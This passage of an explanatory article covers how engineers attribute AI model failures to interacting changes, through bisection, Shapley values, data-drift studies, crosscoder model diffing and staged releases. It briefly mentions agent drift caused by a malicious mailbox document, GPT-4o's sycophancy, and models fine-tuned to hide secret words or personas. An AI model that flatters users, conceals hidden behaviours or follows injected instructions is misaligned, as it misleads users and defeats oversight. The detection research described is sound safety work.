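Bisection also relies on accurate tests, because a single wrong result leads the search to the wrong update. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, the chance of at least one error in six tests is 26%.

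A similar search can work within one agent's task. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that reads an agent's steps backwards from the point that a separate detector flags as the possible start of drift. The search ends when several steps in a row fit the original task. The model also lists any actions that changed something outside the agent, such as sending an email, because restarting the agent won't undo them.

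The method assumes that every step after the start of the drift is off-task. El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge that real agents can return to the task for a while and then drift again, in which case the search could stop too early. Finding the right step also doesn't always reveal the cause. If the agent drifted because of a malicious document in its mailbox, it may read the document again when restarted from an earlier step.

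### What a complete test would require

Each of *n* changes can be present or absent, so there are 2*ⁿ* combinations. Testing every combination takes 8 tests for three changes, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which the changes could be added, but even that may take many tests.

If the changes affect training, testing each combination of them requires training another model. OpenAI named three adjustments in its untested explanation of the GPT-4o update, so testing every combination would take eight models, or more if it repeated each training run to allow for randomness. Removing a line from a system prompt to test its effect takes far less compute.

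Small effects are also hard to measure. The company would need to grade about 3,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 5% to 20%, it would need only about 75 from each. A team could therefore test its own change carefully and miss the effect, even though the combined failure would be easy to detect.

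Testing one change at a time against the current system takes fewer resources. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares a revised harness (the software around a model) with the existing one on the same model. Only revisions that improve the results guide further training. This isolates the harness's effect on that model, but the effect may differ once training has changed the model.

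Changes that overlap in time are harder to separate afterwards. Users may also stop asking a chatbot difficult questions after it answers them badly. Its error rate then falls without any repair, and restoring the old version won't immediately bring those questions back. By the time someone investigates, the provider may have withdrawn the old model, or the operator may have deleted the logs. Some combinations of model and prompt never existed, such as the old model with a prompt that mentions tools it didn't have.

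### Attributing a decline to changes in the data

When a medical or financial model gets worse without an update, the possible causes are changes in its data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide the decline among these changes. The method treats each part of the process that produces the data, such as the distribution of patients' ages or the way vital signs depend on age, as a separate cause. It reweights old cases to estimate how the model would have performed if only some of those parts had changed. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) had already used Shapley values to explain changes in the data themselves, which may not affect a model's accuracy.

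A simple case based on the formulas of Zhang and colleagues shows how input drift and concept drift can interact. Suppose a model predicts that an outcome equals *x*, which is correct at first. Concept drift then changes the true outcome to 2*x*, while input drift raises the average of *x* from 1 to 3, with a variance of 1 throughout. The model's average squared error, leaving out random noise, is:

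- 0 with input drift alone, because the model is still correct for every *x*
- 2 with concept drift alone
- 10 with both

The Shapley values are 4 for input drift and 6 for concept drift. Input drift is harmless by itself, but it gets a large share because it means the model receives more of the cases that it gets badly wrong due to concept drift.

A method that checks one cause after another can give a very different answer. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes such a method for credit scores. It tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a decline, then whether input drift does, and attributes the rest to the model itself. In the example above, that order would assign the whole error of 10 to concept drift. Testing concept drift first would leave 8 of the 10 for input drift.

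Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows which variables influence which and has data on all of them. They show why this matters with an example where a model's error changes by the same amount whether the change began in the input or the outcome. Records alone generally can't show which of the two influences the other.

The researchers also simulated moving a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from hospitals in the Midwestern US to hospitals in the South. The Brier score, which measures the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, got worse by 0.0366. The method attributed 29.5% of this to patients' ages. Adding more older patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%, more than retraining on all the data did. However, the researchers had created part of the age difference by removing some older patients from the Midwestern data. The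 result shows that the method can find a real shift, but the correct shares were unknown. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) present SHIFT, a method that doesn't need a full causal map. It looks for a sizeable group of cases in which performance has dropped too far, then tests which variables could explain the drop. They applied it to a readmission-prediction model that was 6.1% less accurate at a second hospital than at the one where it was trained. In a group that made up 41.8% of the second hospital's patients, accuracy fell by 15.4%.

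The main suspected cause was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the error, input drift no longer caused a significant drop in any group, so the apparent difference between patients was partly due to data processing.

SHIFT flags a variable when the data can't rule it out as an explanation, so a small dataset can leave a long list of possible explanations. Someone still has to investigate them, as Singh and colleagues did. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for a small set of variables that can explain a decline caused by concept drift. A small set is easier to act on, but this approach suits a failure with a few large causes better than one with many small ones.

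The veterans' CAN score would be a difficult case for any of these methods. Kolla and colleagues found that the inputs that shifted had little influence individually but a large influence collectively, and thought they had probably shifted together. If fewer people visit clinics, for example, they also have fewer blood tests. Nineteen inputs have 524,288 possible combinations of shifted and unshifted values, many of them unrealistic, such as far fewer visits with the usual number of tests. Treating the related inputs as one cause would probably be more informative than estimating how much each contributed to the failure.

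Replacing a model adds another possible cause, since both the model and the data may have changed. *TRACE* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much a replacement trained on new data could change performance on the original kind of data. It splits this limit into four parts, including one for the difference between the models and one for the shift in inputs. The limit can help a company decide whether a replacement is safe to release, but its parts aren't shares of the actual change, which may be much smaller.

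### Comparing two versions of a model

A chatbot has no short list of inputs to examine, so researchers compare whole versions of it. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give two models the same prompts and have a third model suggest how their answers differ. Another model then judges, from answers it hasn't seen before, whether each suggested difference can be used to tell the two models apart. A statistical correction limits the number of false findings.

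A test of the method compared two otherwise identical models, one of which had a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. The test covered 36 personas with four runs each, and in every run at least one of the method's suggestions described the right persona. This is a generous standard, since each run produced up to 35 confirmed suggestions, but on average 65% of the groups of prompts led to a correct description. An explicit instruction probably also changes answers more clearly than a subtle update would.

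Other methods compare the two models' internal activations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest that such a comparison could hypothetically have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. They used a crosscoder, a network that learns one list of features to describe both models' activations. A feature is a pattern that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, and they reserved part of the list for features found in only one model. Without knowing to look for it, they found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

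Most of the features that seemed unique to one model didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared in only some training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening before other tests. They also report that it can work poorly for comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself, and the GPT-4o case is probably closer to that than to their comparisons of unrelated models. The suggestion about GPT-4o is therefore plausible but untested.

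Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* why ordinary crosscoders miss small updates. A crosscoder learns to reproduce the activations of the model before and after an update, and a rare, small difference between the two hardly affects its accuracy. They therefore added a penalty for misdescribing that difference. They tested the new crosscoder on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), each fine-tuned to have a known quirk such as a false belief or a secret word. It reliably found features that strengthened or weakened the quirk when the researchers adjusted them, and it performed about as well as an existing method that doesn't use a crosscoder.

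In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) put the difference between an altered model and its original into words, using a network trained to describe activations in plain language. For most of the models that were hiding a secret word, the description contained that word, even before the altered model had written anything. The method was less successful than the best existing methods with models that had learned to give harmful advice.

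Most of these experiments started with one deliberate change, whereas a real update may combine dozens. Comparing the March and June versions of a chatbot can show that the June version is more flattering, but not which change caused this. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about what caused the differences they found. A developer that saved a copy after each stage of training could compare neighbouring copies, but any effect produced by two stages together would be attributed to the later one.

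Tracing a behaviour to its source also requires training records. OpenAI's audit of the goblin habit found a likely source because staff could compare the reward scores of outputs with and without the word.

### When several parties made defensible changes

The changes behind a failure may come from different organisations. Suppose a provider updates its model, an operator shortens its system prompt to save money, and a user starts pasting in much longer documents, with the same error rates as in the refund example. All three had reasonable motives, and each can truthfully say that its change alone would have added only 1 percentage point. But if any one of them had not made its change, the error rate would be 5%.

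Blaming whoever acted last would put all the responsibility on the user, who probably knew least about the other changes. Shapley values would assign each party a third of the causal contribution, but fault also depends on what each party knew, what it had promised and whether it could have tested the combination.

The operator is usually in the best position to test a new model, since it can run the model with its own prompt and some realistic long documents. It can do so only if the provider announces the update and keeps the old version available for a while. Most of the responsibility for a failure therefore seems to lie with the operator if the provider gave proper notice, but more of it lies with the provider if the model changed silently. The user could reasonably be expected to check an important answer, but not to know that a prompt had become shorter.

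Shared responsibility can easily mean that nobody looks at the whole system, as happened with the decisions that led to the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. One remedy is to decide in advance who must test the combined changes. The FDA does this for medical devices by asking the manufacturer to test its planned changes together. A small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can't test every combination, but it could test each new version of the whole product on a fixed set of typical tasks.

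### When one change really is the main cause

Many failures are simpler than the refund example. The readmission model's problems came largely from one badly extracted variable, and the caching bug in Claude Code would have caused harm even without the other two changes. If the effects of changes add up, then adding a change alone, removing it from the full set and calculating its Shapley value all give the same estimate of its effect.

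To check for interactions among ten changes, a company can test the original system, the full set, each change alone, and the full set with each change removed in turn. This takes 22 versions instead of 1,024. If adding each change to the original system has about the same effect as adding it to the other nine, interactions are probably small, and the company can concentrate on the changes with the largest effects.

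A failure is much easier to trace if every answer's log entry includes the model version, system prompt, settings and date, because engineers can then see whether errors cluster around a particular version, prompt, setting or date.

Staged release can catch the problem before most users see it. Suppose the refund company has already changed the model and the prompt, and then relaxes the automatic check for a random 5% of users. Their error rate is 20% while everyone else's is 5%. Both groups use the chatbot in the same week, so seasonal changes and news events affect them equally. Grading about 75 answers from each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it could restore the check within hours.

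For changes that don't require retraining, the company could also switch each one on or off at random for different users. All eight combinations would then run at the same time, so the company could measure the interaction directly. About an eighth of the users in the experiment would get the worst combination, so the company should keep the experiment small and stop it early if errors rise.

It's unclear how many failures have one main cause. Published accounts may overstate the number, because engineers tend to stop looking once undoing a change makes the problem go away. In the refund example, undoing any one of the three changes would look like a successful fix. But the error rate would still be 5%, two and a half times the original rate, and another change that weakened the same safeguard could bring the failure back.
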